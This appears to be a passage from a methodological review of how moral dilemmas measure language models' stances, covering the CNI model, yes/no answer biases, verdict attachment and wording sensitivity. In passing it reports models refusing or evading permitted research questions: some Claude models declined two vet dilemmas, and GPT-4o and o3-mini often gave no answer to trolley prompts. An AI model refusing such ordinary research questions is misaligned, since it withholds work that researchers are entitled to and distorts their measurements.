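As Gawronski and Ng explain, researchers write each dilemma in four versions. A norm forbids the act in two of them and requires it in the other two. Within each pair, acting does more good than harm in one version and more harm than good in the other. The trolley and footbridge cases belong to only one of the four types, in which the norm forbids the act and acting does more good than harm.

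The model describes an answer as the result of up to three steps. The consequences determine the choice with probability C. If they don't, the norm determines it with probability N. If neither does, the respondent chooses inaction with probability I and action with probability 1 − I. C and N range from 0 (no influence) to 1. I = 0.5 is neutral, and anything higher is a preference for inaction. Gawronski and Ng stress that these numbers describe patterns in the answers, not the mental processes behind them.

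The probability of acting is the sum of all the routes that lead to action. In every version, the respondent may act although neither the consequences nor the norm has settled the matter. The probability of this is

r = (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

The consequences add C when the benefits are greater than the costs, and the norm adds (1 − C)N when it requires the act.

Two invented models, P and Q, both have C = 0.10. P has N = 0.80 and I = 0.50, so it mostly follows the norm and has no general preference for inaction. Q has N = 0 and I = 0.90, so it ignores the norm and nearly always does nothing unless the consequences settle the choice. Yet r is 0.09 for both models (0.90 × 0.20 × 0.50 for P and 0.90 × 1 × 0.10 for Q). The table applies the equations to a dilemma that Gawronski and Ng reprint, about a hospital director and a student with a contagious virus and a weak immune system.

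| Norm and benefits | The act | Probability of acting | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids; benefits greater | Give the student a drug that will kill her but stop a virus deadly to children and old people | C + r | 19% | 19% |
| Forbids; benefits smaller | Give her the same drug to stop a virus that causes stomach cramps | r | 9% | 9% |
| Requires; benefits greater | Take her out of quarantine to save her life, at the risk of spreading cramps | C + (1 − C)N + r | 91% | 19% |
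| Requires; benefits smaller | Take her out of quarantine to save her life, at the risk of spreading the deadly virus | (1 − C)N + r | 81% | 9% |

P and Q both refuse the standard sacrifice 81% of the time, so a study that used only trolley-type dilemmas would classify both as deontological. But when the norm requires action, P usually saves the student, while Q usually leaves her in quarantine to die.

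A researcher can calculate the three values from the percentages alone. C is the gap between the versions with greater and smaller benefits, which is 0.19 − 0.09 = 0.10 for both models. The gap between the versions where the norm requires and forbids the act is (1 − C)N. For P this gap is 0.91 − 0.19 = 0.72, so N is 0.72 / 0.90 = 0.80. For Q the gap is zero, so N is zero. The value of r then gives I. Real data rarely fit exactly, so researchers use software to find the values that best reproduce the four percentages. Because there are four percentages and only three unknowns, they can also check whether the model fits the data.

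### What the CNI model has found in people

People don't always lean towards inaction on these dilemmas. *More utilitarian judgment in Internet addiction?* reports values of 0.12 for C, 0.25 for N and 0.45 for I in one sample. The I value is just below 0.5, which indicates a slight preference for action. Participants with internet addiction had a lower N than the others (0.20 against 0.36), while C and I did not differ significantly. A trolley study might have described the addicted group as more utilitarian, but its members were not significantly more sensitive to consequences than the others.

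Gawronski and Ng also compared 702 Polish participants' CNI values with their answers to the two trolley cases. A stronger preference for inaction was associated with less support for pushing the man off the footbridge, but was not significantly related to support for pulling the lever. The footbridge case, which separates the two theories better, therefore also seems more affected by a preference for inaction.

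Across several studies, people preferred inaction more strongly and were less sensitive to norms when researchers asked what they would do than when researchers asked what was acceptable. In a trolley dilemma, the stronger preference for inaction lowers the percentage of utilitarian answers and the weaker sensitivity to norms raises it, so the percentage may hardly move even though both influences have changed.

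I is the least reliable of the three values. When people repeated the test a month later, the correlation between their two scores was 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I. *CAN Algorithm*, which proposes an alternative method, adds that the original 24 dilemmas are too few to give reliable values for an individual. Researchers have since expanded the set to 48. Asking a language model the same 24 questions thousands of times reduces random error, but the result still depends on those particular dilemmas.

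### Groups of language models

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) applied the CNI dilemmas to six language models. Each model rated how acceptable a decision was from 1 to 7, both alone and after copies of it had discussed the dilemma in twos or threes. In dilemmas about directly harming one person to help others, all six models rated the harmful act as more acceptable after discussion, although for GPT-4.1 the change was significant only in groups of three.

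To find out why, Keshmirian and colleagues compared the ratings for each of the four CNI types, rather than reporting estimates of C, N and I. Across all six models combined, the ratings rose significantly only where the act produced the better outcome and followed the norm. They concluded that discussion had made the models more sensitive to outcomes without changing their sensitivity to norms or preference for inaction.

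The result doesn't support this conclusion. In that type of dilemma, sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to the norm and a general readiness to act all favour the act, so an increase in any of them could have raised the ratings. Greater sensitivity to consequences should also have raised the ratings where the act produced the better outcome but broke the norm, yet the combined ratings there did not change significantly. Keshmirian and colleagues also compare the models with people inconsistently, saying in their CNI analysis that the overall pattern resembles that of human groups, which become more sensitive to consequences, but in their abstract that the causes differ.

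The study's separate comparison of harmful acts and harmful omissions is more useful here. If discussion simply made models more utilitarian, they should become more accepting of both when the harm brings a greater benefit. Qwen2.5 became less accepting of harmful acts and more accepting of harmful omissions, which is consistent with a stronger preference for inaction. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on acts and became much less accepting of omissions. The "utilitarian boost" that Keshmirian and colleagues describe therefore depends partly on whether the utilitarian choice is to act.

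### Is the preference for inaction a moral view?

Calling the preference for inaction a bias assumes that acting and not acting are morally equivalent when they lead to the same outcome. Many deontologists reject this. They hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, which is one reason to think that a person may not kill one to save five. On this view, a model that answers "no" twice may be following a moral principle.

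In the deer example, suppose the driver believes that killing the deer would be wrong, but also that she has no duty to prevent other people from doing it. She would not ask her friend to kill the deer, and she would not stop him either. Her two answers lead to opposite outcomes, but both follow from the same view about what she herself may do.

Lee and colleagues would classify this driver as showing omission bias. They chose their dilemmas on the same assumption, expecting any role that applied its philosophy consistently to favour the same outcome in both versions, so they ignored a double "no" when they looked for disagreement between the roles. It is fair to expect this consistency from a utilitarian, who cares only about outcomes, but a deontologist who distinguishes doing from allowing need not favour the same outcome in both versions. They do say that their omission rate does not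 imply that either action or inaction is morally better.

Gawronski and Ng accept that one could describe a general preference for inaction as deontological, since it conforms to the norm "first, do no harm". They still measure it separately from sensitivity to norms, because the two presumably have different psychological causes and the same factor can affect them differently. Separate measurement seems better for language models too, because a researcher who combines the two can't later tell which one a change to the prompt has affected.

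The distinction between doing and allowing also can't justify every double "no". In another pair from Lee and colleagues, someone has promised to repay an old debt to a relative. In the action version, he has not started the repayment, and the question is "Will you initiate the repayment?" In the omission version, he has already scheduled a bank transfer, and the question is "Will you cancel the scheduled transfer?" Answering "no" to both means breaking the promise in the first version and keeping it in the second. A deontologist who takes promises seriously would start the payment, because keeping this promise requires action. Model Q is similarly hard to defend when the student's life is at stake and the only risk to others is stomach cramps. A principle against doing harm might permit the director to leave her in quarantine, but it gives him little reason to prefer it.

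A paired test can rule out a fixed preference for one outcome, but if a model says "no" to both versions, the test can't show whether the cause is a distinction between doing and allowing, a general reluctance to act, a habit of saying "no", or respect for someone else's decision. The two versions of the deer scenario differ in more than the default, since the friend is waiting for instructions in one and has already decided in the other. Lee and colleagues told GPT-5 not to use bosses or other authority figures in this role, because a model might then say "no" out of deference, but a friend's decision may also influence the model's answer.

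Researchers could test the moral explanation for a model's inaction by varying what the act involves. A model that distinguishes doing from allowing should be less willing to act when acting would injure someone than when it would only require some money or effort, and it should act when a promise requires it. If the model is as reluctant to repay a debt as to kill a deer, its inaction is poor evidence of deontology.

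## Can a moral stance be separated from a habit of saying yes or no?

A model that answers "no" to both versions of a paired dilemma may object to acting, or it may just tend to write "no". Cheung and colleagues found this tendency in most of the models they tested. Survey researchers usually worry about the opposite habit in people, called acquiescence bias, which is a tendency to agree with whatever a question proposes. It is one reason guides to survey design advise against yes-or-no questions. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), Braun found that putting a question into yes-or-no form significantly changed language models' answers, across several tasks and in English, German and Polish.

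This shows that the format affects the answers, but not what a model's moral leaning would be without that effect. Huang tries to estimate both the leaning and the habit of saying yes or no from the same set of answers.

### The crossed battery

Huang's twenty dilemmas come from Cheung and colleagues' materials, nineteen of them word for word. In each, the utilitarian answer follows cost-benefit reasoning rather than a moral rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered the dilemmas in 23 configurations, which differ mainly in how much reasoning Huang requested before the answer. Each of the 1,353,104 requests started a new conversation at temperature 1. Some Claude models refused to answer two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results cover the other eighteen.

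The battery is "crossed" because it combines every version of one irrelevant feature with every version of the others. One part uses yes-or-no questions and varies their polarity (whether they ask for approval or opposition) and the order in which "yes" and "no" appear. Another part replaces "yes" and "no" with neutral labels, and a third uses numerical ratings. Huang also collected free-text decisions.

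### What one flipped question can show

After the story, the prompt continues with either "Do you APPROVE" or "Do you OPPOSE", followed by a description of the utilitarian course of action and an instruction to answer only yes or no. The two prompts differ only in the verb.

Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the utilitarian course when "yes" stands for it, and p₋ the probability when "no" stands for it. The approve question gives p₊ and the oppose question gives p₋. Huang then calculates

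z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (the stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (the bias).

Suppose p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.4. The stance is 0.9 + 0.4 − 1 = 0.3, and the bias is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. Both measures run from −1 to +1. A stance of 0.3 means the model gives the utilitarian answer 65% of the time, averaged across the two questions, since 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.3. A researcher who asked only the first question would have reported 90% utilitarian answers, while one who asked only the second would have reported 40% and probably called the model deontological.

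This model says "yes" to 90% of the approve questions and 60% of the oppose questions. The 30-point difference between the two rates measures its stance rather than its bias. Its bias toward "yes" shows in its overall rate of 75%. A consistent model would say "yes" exactly half the time, because every "yes" to one question would go with a "no" to the other.

A bias of 0.5 could still come from a preference for the affirmative verdict, for the word "yes" or for the first option. Asking the same pair of questions many more times would not show which preference is responsible.

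### Separating the word from its position

Huang therefore asks both questions again with "no" printed before "yes". If d₁ is the bias with "yes" first and d₂ the bias with "no" first, then

position term = ½(d₁ − d₂)

word term = ½(d₁ + d₂).

A pull toward the word "yes" raises both d₁ and d₂. A pull toward the first option raises d₁ but lowers d₂, because d₂ is measured with "no" first. Suppose the model above has p₊ = 0.7 and p₋ = 0.6 when "no" comes first. Then d₂ is 0.1, the word term is ½(0.5 + 0.1) = 0.3, and the position term is ½(0.5 − 0.1) = 0.2. The two terms add up to the original bias of 0.5, and the stance is 0.3 in both orders. Huang repeats this for twelve pairs of phrasings per dilemma so that the result doesn't depend on a single phrasing.

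The name "word term" is slightly misleading, because the term combines a preference for the word with any preference for the affirmative verdict.

### What neutral labels add

To separate these two, Huang tells the model to answer with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no, and then swaps the meanings of the letters. Two verbs, two letter meanings and two printed orders make eight versions of each question. The table shows how four invented respondents, each with one fixed habit, would answer them. A plus sign means the answer endorses the question's proposal, and a minus sign means the answer rejects it.

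| Question | "A" means | Printed first | Favours the utilitarian course | Picks "A" | Picks the first option | Gives the affirmative verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? | Yes | Yes | + | + | + | + |
| Approve? | Yes | No | + | + | − | + |
| Approve? | No | Yes | + | − | + | + |
| Approve? | No | No | + | − | − | + |
| Oppose? | Yes | Yes | − | + | + | + |
| Oppose? | Yes | No | − | + | − | + |
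| Oppose? | No | Yes | − | − | + | + |
| Oppose? | No | No | − | − | − | + |

If every plus counts as +1 and every minus as −1, the first three habits average zero and the last averages +1. This average is verdict attachment, a preference for giving the affirmative verdict that remains after the words, labels and positions balance out. We can calculate the other effects by comparing halves of the table. For example, the stance is half the difference between the average for the approve rows and the average for the oppose rows, and it is zero for the last three respondents.

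Balancing the order alone would not separate a moral stance from a habit of saying yes or no. A study that asks for approval also needs to control for that habit. Wasson and colleagues, who describe presenting both orders as standard practice, didn't need this extra control because choosing the worse of two violations neither endorses nor rejects a proposal.

### Two models with opposite problems

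Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning switched off, had the largest apparent bias in the study, at −0.91, where −1 would mean answering "no" every time. This is the sum of a word term of −0.70 and a position term of −0.21, which reflects a tendency to choose the last option. Its verdict attachment, the tendency to accept or reject proposals whatever the wording, was only +0.04, with an interval that includes zero. Sonnet 4.5 therefore favored the word "no", especially when it was the last option, rather than rejecting proposals in general. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern less strongly.

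GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning effort set to "none", had an apparent bias of −0.08, indistinguishable from zero, and a word term of −0.03. It would pass an ordinary test that flips the question and balances the order. But its verdict attachment was +0.42, the largest in the study, meaning it endorsed the proposal in about 71% of its letter answers, even though half the questions asked it to approve of a course of action and half asked it to oppose the same course.

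The table converts Huang's estimates into the percentage of utilitarian answers to each question, which makes the consequences for a moral label easier to see. The percentages are averaged over the printed orders and, where letters were used, over the letters' meanings.

| Model and answer format | "Do you approve?" | "Do you oppose?" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, yes or no | 8% | 78% | 43% |
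| Sonnet 4.5, A or B | 53% | 49% | 51% |
| Luna, yes or no | 41% | 44% | 42% |
| Luna, A or B | 57% | 15% | 36% |

With yes-or-no answers, Sonnet 4.5 looks strongly deontological on one question and strongly utilitarian on the other, while Luna looks steady. With letters, Luna shows this split and Sonnet 4.5 looks steady. Ranking the two models by their utilitarian answers to "Do you approve?" would put Luna far ahead with yes-or-no answers but only slightly ahead with letters. The averages are much closer than the separate answers, so balancing helps a lot even when a model has a strong habit.

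The figures for Sonnet 4.5 are less complete than the others. Huang uses only complete sets of answers, and 42.6% of this model's planned yes-or-no sets were complete, because many replies contained no readable answer. Most of the unreadable replies came from prompts with "no" printed first. The letter results for Sonnet 4.5 cover only eleven dilemmas. The model's habit of answering "no" is too strong for the missing replies to explain, but the estimated split between the effects of word and position may be inaccurate.

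### How general is verdict attachment?

Huang says that balancing words and positions cannot expose verdict attachment. Balancing cannot separate it from a word effect, but the ordinary flip would catch a model that tended to endorse proposals, because the model would say "yes" to both yes-or-no questions. Luna did not say "yes" to both. A pull of roughly the same size toward the word "no" may have cancelled its preference for the affirmative verdict, but Huang's other results do not show such a pull. When the arbitrary labels were "I do" and "I do not", Luna leaned toward "I do". It seems more likely that Luna handles the question differently when it has to translate its verdict into a label.

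Luna's verdict attachment does not depend on the letters A and B. Huang repeated the eight-version design with the numerals 1 and 2, plus and minus signs, the Chinese words for yes and no, and "I do" and "I do not". Luna's verdict attachment was positive with every pair of labels at all three levels of reasoning effort, from +0.16 to +0.42. The labels did matter for Claude Sonnet 5, which Huang presents as a similar case. It scored +0.26 with letters and +0.25 with numerals but −0.10 with plus and minus signs.

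The result does depend on the verbs. Huang reran the test on three models, replacing "approve" and "oppose" with pairs of complete questions about opposite actions, like "Would you break the promise?" and "Would you keep the promise?" Luna's verdict attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, and its interval now included zero. The results with numerals and signs fell by similar amounts. Luna's apparent yes-no bias grew from −0.08 to −0.35, so it would now have failed the ordinary test it had passed before.

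The +0.42 therefore measures how Luna answers questions containing "approve" and "oppose", not how readily it agrees in general. Huang says this in the supplement but reports the number without this qualification in the abstract. This makes classifying models harder, because even a fully balanced test measures the bias for only one way of asking.

### Ratings as a reference point

To estimate a stance without yes-or-no answers, Huang asks the model to rate how morally acceptable each course of action is on a numerical scale. The question has 24 versions, which combine two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings (whether the course is acceptable, whether it is right, and whether one should take it), both directions of the scale, and both courses. Huang converts the ratings to a range from 0 to 1, then subtracts the average for the rule-following course from the average for the utilitarian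 one. The result, θ (theta), runs from −1 to +1. A model that rates the utilitarian course at 0.60 and the rule-following course at 0.45 has θ = +0.15 on that dilemma, a slight utilitarian leaning.

The ratings were fairly consistent. Estimates of θ for the same dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, depending on the model and its settings, while the yes-or-no biases reached 0.9. The gap is large, although the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the first is a spread around an average and the second is a difference between two formats. Adding scales with negative numbers, such as −10 to +10, shifted θ by no more than 0.06 on average in any configuration.

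The balanced yes-or-no answers also put the dilemmas in much the same order as the ratings. The correlation between z and θ across dilemmas was 0.92 for Luna, 0.88 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.81 for Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 said "no" so often that any single answer gave almost no information, but the small differences between its answers still indicated which sacrifices it treated as more acceptable.

Two measures can rank the dilemmas in the same order and still give different overall levels, and a label such as "utilitarian" refers to the overall level. Ratings may also be flawed. A model that gives every course a cautious 5 or 6 would have a θ near zero and look undecided, even if it always chose the utilitarian course when it had to choose. Huang treats θ as a reference within each model and does not assume that +0.3 means the same thing in two different models.

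### Why the bias appears only near a tie

A habit of saying "no" matters most when the model has little else to go on. If it strongly favours one course, the habit has to overcome a strong preference to change the answer. Huang describes this with the equation

p± = σ((θ ± m)/s),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), the logistic function, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The first parameter, m, is the model's susceptibility, or how far the wording shifts it, in the same units as θ. The second, s, describes how sharply the answer changes as θ moves from one side of zero to the other. Huang calls s "decisiveness", although a smaller s means a more decisive model.

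If m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a close call with θ = 0.05 gives p₊ = σ(0.25/0.1) = σ(2.5) = 0.92 and p₋ = σ(−0.15/0.1) = σ(−1.5) = 0.18, so the bias is 0.74. A clear case with θ = 0.8 gives p₊ = σ(10) and p₋ = σ(6), both above 0.99, and the bias is 0.002. The second row of the table shows the results for a model that is just as susceptible but less decisive.

| Model | Bias on a close call (θ = 0.05) | Bias on a clear case (θ = 0.8) |
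|---|---|---|
| m = 0.2, s = 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.002 |
| m = 0.2, s = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The choice of dilemmas can therefore make the same model look biased or unbiased. A test with two such close calls and sixteen clear cases would give the more decisive model an average bias of 0.08. With sixteen close calls and two clear cases, the average would be 0.66. A researcher who used the first test might conclude that the model is robust, when the test had too few close calls to reveal the bias.

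Huang finds three different reasons for a small average yes-no bias among the real models. GPT-5.4-mini, with reasoning off, was close enough to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas that a bias could have shown, but its estimated susceptibility to the answer word was only −0.03. This is the study's best evidence of robustness, though the interval of −0.12 to +0.09 allows for a modest effect. The robustness also applies only to the words, since the same model had a verdict attachment of +0.22 with letters.

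Gemini 3 Flash had an average bias of −0.03, but it was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas and strongly favoured the utilitarian course on most of the others. The fitted values suggest a tendency to answer "no" and a weaker tendency to choose the first option, which partly cancel when "yes" comes first. If the model were exactly undecided, the tendency to answer "no" would by itself produce a bias of about −0.5. The small average could therefore hide a larger bias, but this estimate depends on very few dilemmas and its interval reaches zero, so it does not establish one.

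For Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, s was about 0.03, so its answers switched almost completely from one course to the other within a narrow range of θ. Few dilemmas fall within that range, and Huang could not determine how susceptible the model is there.

If m and s describe the model rather than the test, they should predict its bias on new dilemmas. Huang tested this on Haiku 4.5 with ten new dilemmas, fixing the predictions before reading any yes-or-no answers. The predicted average word term was −0.44 and the observed one was −0.49. The predicted average position term was −0.37 and the observed one was −0.32. Both predictions were good, but assuming that the average position term would stay the same as before gave a better prediction of it. Predictions for individual dilemmas were weak, with correlations of 0.20 for the word term and 0.39 for the position term. The equation explains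 well why bias doesn't show up on easy tests, but its fitted values cannot yet reliably correct a model's answer to a particular dilemma.

### What reasoning changed

These habits might disappear if the model reasons before it answers, but this is hard to test because requests for reasoning often produced little or none.

| Model and requested reasoning | Calls with no reasoning | Median reasoning tokens |
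|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low effort | 96.5% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, budget of 8,000 tokens | 3.5% | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort | 12.1% | 656 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 99.1% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, low effort | 60.5% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, high effort | 31.6% | 65 |

Sonnet 5 at low effort and Sonnet 5 without reasoning are nearly identical conditions, so researchers who compared them could easily conclude that reasoning makes no difference.

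Where models did reason at length, the largest biases shrank. On matched questions, the apparent bias moved toward zero by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. Reasoning did not reduce every kind of bias. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort moved the position term from −0.13 to −0.02 but barely changed the word term, which was −0.15 without reasoning and about −0.16 with it. Using the standard rules, Huang could read only 65% of the maximum-effort replies to these questions, mostly because the model had put its answer in bold with a full stop inside. With more lenient rules, the word term was −0.11, and Huang still found no clear change from the condition without reasoning.

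More reasoning could also increase a bias. The apparent bias of GPT-5.4-mini rose from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort. Luna's apparent bias hardly changed across the same three settings (−0.08, −0.07 and −0.09), while its verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. Huang takes this as a case where an ordinary flip test would not detect a real improvement. Part of the explanation may be that Luna seldom reasoned about the yes-or-no questions. Even at high effort, it produced no reasoning tokens on 62% of those calls, compared with 21% of calls with letter answers.

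Reasoning can also change how utilitarian a model appears, and this must be distinguished from a change in bias. High effort raised the average θ in the GPT models by 0.10 to 0.19, so their ratings moved toward the utilitarian course. Opus 5's results are harder to interpret. At maximum reasoning, its balanced share of utilitarian answers rose from 53% to 67% with letters and by 16 percentage points with yes-or-no answers, but its ratings did not detectably change.

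Greater decisiveness could explain this. Opus 5 rated the utilitarian course higher in 13 of the 18 dilemmas, with or without reasoning, but often only slightly higher. It rated the rule-following course much higher in most of the other five, so its average θ was close to zero. A model that always chose the course it rated higher would give the utilitarian answer in 13 of 18 cases, or 72%, while a hesitant model with the same ratings would be closer to 50%. If so, reasoning made Opus 5 follow its existing preferences more consistently, and a researcher who saw only the choices would report that reasoning had made it more utilitarian.

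### How much weight the results can bear

The 1.35 million calls measure each model's answers to these dilemmas very precisely, but every comparison rests on at most eighteen dilemmas, and Huang calculates the intervals by resampling those eighteen. Even this may overstate the evidence, because the eighteen come from only twelve stories, and several are versions of the same case, such as an act and the corresponding omission. In a simulation, Huang found that the nominal 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. Results whose intervals barely exclude zero are therefore weak evidence, but the largest results, such as Sonnet 4.5's word term, are safe from this problem.

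With so many comparisons, some would look significant by chance. Of the 276 bias estimates in the main results, 139 had intervals that excluded zero, when about 14 would be expected if there were no bias. After a correction for multiple comparisons and the removal of very small effects, 20 of the 23 configurations still showed at least one bias. The exceptions were the two Gemini models and GPT-5.5 at high effort. The claim that these habits are common is therefore well supported, though the results don't show that every configuration has one.

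The models may have been trained on these familiar texts. A model that learned a standard answer to a dilemma may favor it more strongly than any answer to a new problem of the same kind, which would hide bias in the way described above. Comparing two formats within one model partly avoids this difficulty because both use the same story, but it doesn't show how large the bias would be in an unfamiliar case.

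The most basic assumption is that approving and opposing are exact complements, so anyone who does not approve of a course of action must oppose it, but people often do neither. A person who thinks a sacrifice is permissible but regrettable might honestly answer "no" both when asked whether they approve of it and when asked whether they oppose it. Huang's formula would count this as a bias toward "no".

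Neutrality doesn't fit the other results for the Claude models that said "no" most often. A respondent who neither approved nor opposed would also reject both proposals when answering with letters, and would have a strongly negative verdict attachment. Sonnet 4.5's verdict attachment was +0.04 with letters and −0.13 with numerals, compared with a word term of −0.70. When Huang replaced "approve" and "oppose" with questions about two opposite actions, which leave less room for neutrality, the word term became more negative, at −0.85. For Luna, however, changing the questions removed most of the verdict attachment. Its answers to "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?" may reflect how it interprets those two verbs as much as any preference for saying yes.

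## Does rewording the question change the moral answer?

Wording can also change the moral label itself, as a dispute over OpenAI's models shows.

### The reported "utilitarian turn"

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model that generates intermediate reasoning before it replies. The study put the trolley and footbridge cases to each model 1,000 times with default settings. Each prompt named the dilemma, asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?", and requested only a yes or no and the number of deaths.

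In both cases o1-mini said "yes" far more often than GPT-4o. Pfeffer and colleagues called this clear evidence of a systematic shift in ethical stance, which they described as a "utilitarian turn". The psychologist Joshua Greene had linked utilitarian judgment in people to cool deliberation, and Pfeffer and colleagues asked whether better logical abilities might also make models more utilitarian as a side effect. They acknowledged that they had not varied the prompts or tried other dilemmas.

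Himmelreich repeated the test with the same version of GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so he used its closest successor, o3-mini, and the larger reasoning model o3. He also tested GPT-4o-mini, a small model without reasoning. The table shows the percentage of "yes" and "no" replies. The rest were refusals or gave no clear answer.

| Study and model | Trolley: yes | Trolley: no | Footbridge: yes | Footbridge: no |
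|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfeffer and colleagues, GPT-4o | 41.5 | 30.7 | 0.0 | 89.0 |
| Pfeffer and colleagues, o1-mini | 99.2 | 0.0 | 40.1 | 19.4 |
| Himmelreich, GPT-4o | 30.3 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 96.1 |
| Himmelreich, GPT-4o-mini | 99.2 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 92.3 |
| Himmelreich, o3-mini | 100.0 | 0.0 | 3.4 | 8.1 |
| Himmelreich, o3 | 87.2 | 0.0 | 10.2 | 37.1 |

GPT-4o-mini's results count against the idea that reasoning makes a model utilitarian. It doesn't reason, yet it answered "yes" to the lever question 99% of the time. It also answered "yes" to the footbridge question more often than o3-mini, which mostly refused to answer. These results all come from the original wording.

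### Four wordings of each question

Himmelreich then sent each model four versions of each question, 100 times per version. One was the original, and another reversed the answer options to "No or Yes". A "described" version replaced the name of the dilemma with an account of who would die in each case, but still asked "Should I pull the lever?" or "Should I push the person off the bridge?" The last version, which he calls "neutral", kept the name but asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of "yes" replies.

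| Case | Model | Original | "No or Yes" | Described | "Permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | GPT-4o | 14 | 14 | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley | GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley | o3 | 86 | 94 | 94 | 97 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge | GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge | o3-mini | 2 | 2 | 71 | 53 |
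| Footbridge | o3 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 9 |

With 100 replies, sampling error is at most about 10 percentage points either way, so it can't explain GPT-4o's rise from 14% to 100% on the trolley case. The original wording had produced 30% nine days earlier. A researcher using either of the last two wordings would have found no utilitarian turn on the trolley case, because all four models would have scored at least 94%.

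Himmelreich concludes that the trolley finding does not survive and that the footbridge finding survives "with blemishes". The table supports the first conclusion better than the second. In his closing summary, he writes that the models without reasoning scored 0% on every footbridge wording, but GPT-4o-mini scored 7% on the original and 92% on the permissibility question. He acknowledges this in a footnote. On the permissibility question, the two models without reasoning averaged 46% and the two reasoning models averaged 31%. The reasoning models were clearly more utilitarian only when the prompt described the case. He also writes that the reasoning models did not refuse or evade on any trolley wording, but o3 gave no clear answer to the original trolley wording 14% of the time.

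### Why did GPT-4o's answers change?

Himmelreich thinks GPT-4o scored low because the request for advice triggered safety refusals. But the described version also asks for advice, in the same words, and GPT-4o answered "yes" every time. Asking "Should I?" is therefore not enough to cause the refusals.

Missing information may have contributed. "The Trolley Problem" refers to a family of cases, and in some of its unclear replies GPT-4o asked which one the user meant. The described version specifies the case. Also, as printed in Himmelreich's list of prompts, the described and permissibility versions request only a yes or no, not the number of deaths. If he sent them in that form, GPT-4o may have answered more readily because it had less to specify.

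He also suggests that the refusals hide a utilitarian disposition, but one of his additional trolley prompts casts doubt on this. When he named the case and asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o answered "no" 59% of the time and "yes" 38% of the time, leaving few refusals that could hide such a disposition. However, this prompt asks what the model should do rather than what the user should do.

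The design also omits a version that describes the case and asks whether the act is permissible. Himmelreich named the case and asked "Should I?", named it and asked about permissibility, and described it and asked "Should I?" The omission matters most for o3's answers on the footbridge case. When the prompt described the case, o3 answered that the user should push in 43% of replies, but when the prompt named it, o3 answered that pushing was permissible in only 9%. It is inconsistent to hold that a person should do something impermissible, so either the description made o3 more likely to endorse pushing, or its answers to the two questions are inconsistent. The missing version would help to distinguish these explanations.

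### Advice and permission

"Should I?" and "Is it permissible?" are different questions, although Himmelreich describes his wordings as semantically equivalent. Many acts are permissible but not required, such as giving a kidney to a stranger. Someone who sees an act this way can answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second. The table shows how four coherent moral views would answer if "should" means "ought to" and "no" means only "it is not true that I ought to."

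| Moral view | Should I pull? | May I pull? | Should I push? | May I push? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One must always bring about the best outcome | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One may divert a threat, but needn't, and may not push | No | Yes | No | No |
| One ought to divert a threat, but may not push | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One may never cause a death | No | No | No | No |

Three of the four views permit pulling the lever, but only one of those three is utilitarian, so GPT-4o's 99% on the permissibility question is weak evidence of utilitarianism. Its answers to the described cases, 100% for the lever and 0% for pushing, match the third row, which many deontologists could accept. Himmelreich's claim that all the models share a utilitarian default goes further than these results support, although he warns elsewhere that trolley answers may not measure a utilitarian commitment.

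GPT-4o-mini's answers could also form a coherent position, that one ought to pull the lever and may, but need not, push the man. That would explain why its footbridge score was 0% when the prompt described the case and asked "Should I?" but 92% when it asked about permission. This reading is generous, because GPT-4o-mini was the model that kept saying "yes" after Himmelreich reversed what "yes" meant. But a habit of saying "yes" can't fully explain its answers either, since it nearly always said "no" when he asked whether to push.

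### Formatting, paraphrase and a different question

Studies of prompt sensitivity often group three kinds of change together.

A formatting change alters the layout, order or labels, but not the sentences that state the dilemma and the question. Himmelreich's switch to "No or Yes" is an example.

A paraphrase asks the same thing in different words. "Would it be wrong to pull the lever?" and "Would pulling the lever be wrong?" are paraphrases of each other. So are two descriptions of the same accident if they give the same decision-maker the same facts with the same certainty.

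A reworded question is a different moral question if the rewording changes something that a reasonable moral view could treat as relevant, such as who decides, what the act would do, or whether the user is asking about duty or permission.

Two wordings ask different questions if the correct answers to them differ under some coherent moral view. In that case, a changed answer is not necessarily an error. If there is no such view, and the answers change more than they do across repeated runs of the same prompt, the wording has caused an artifact. By this test, changing "Should I?" to "Is it permissible?" changes the question. Replacing a dilemma's name with a description is close to a paraphrase for a reader who knows the standard case, but the description also supplies facts that the name leaves open.

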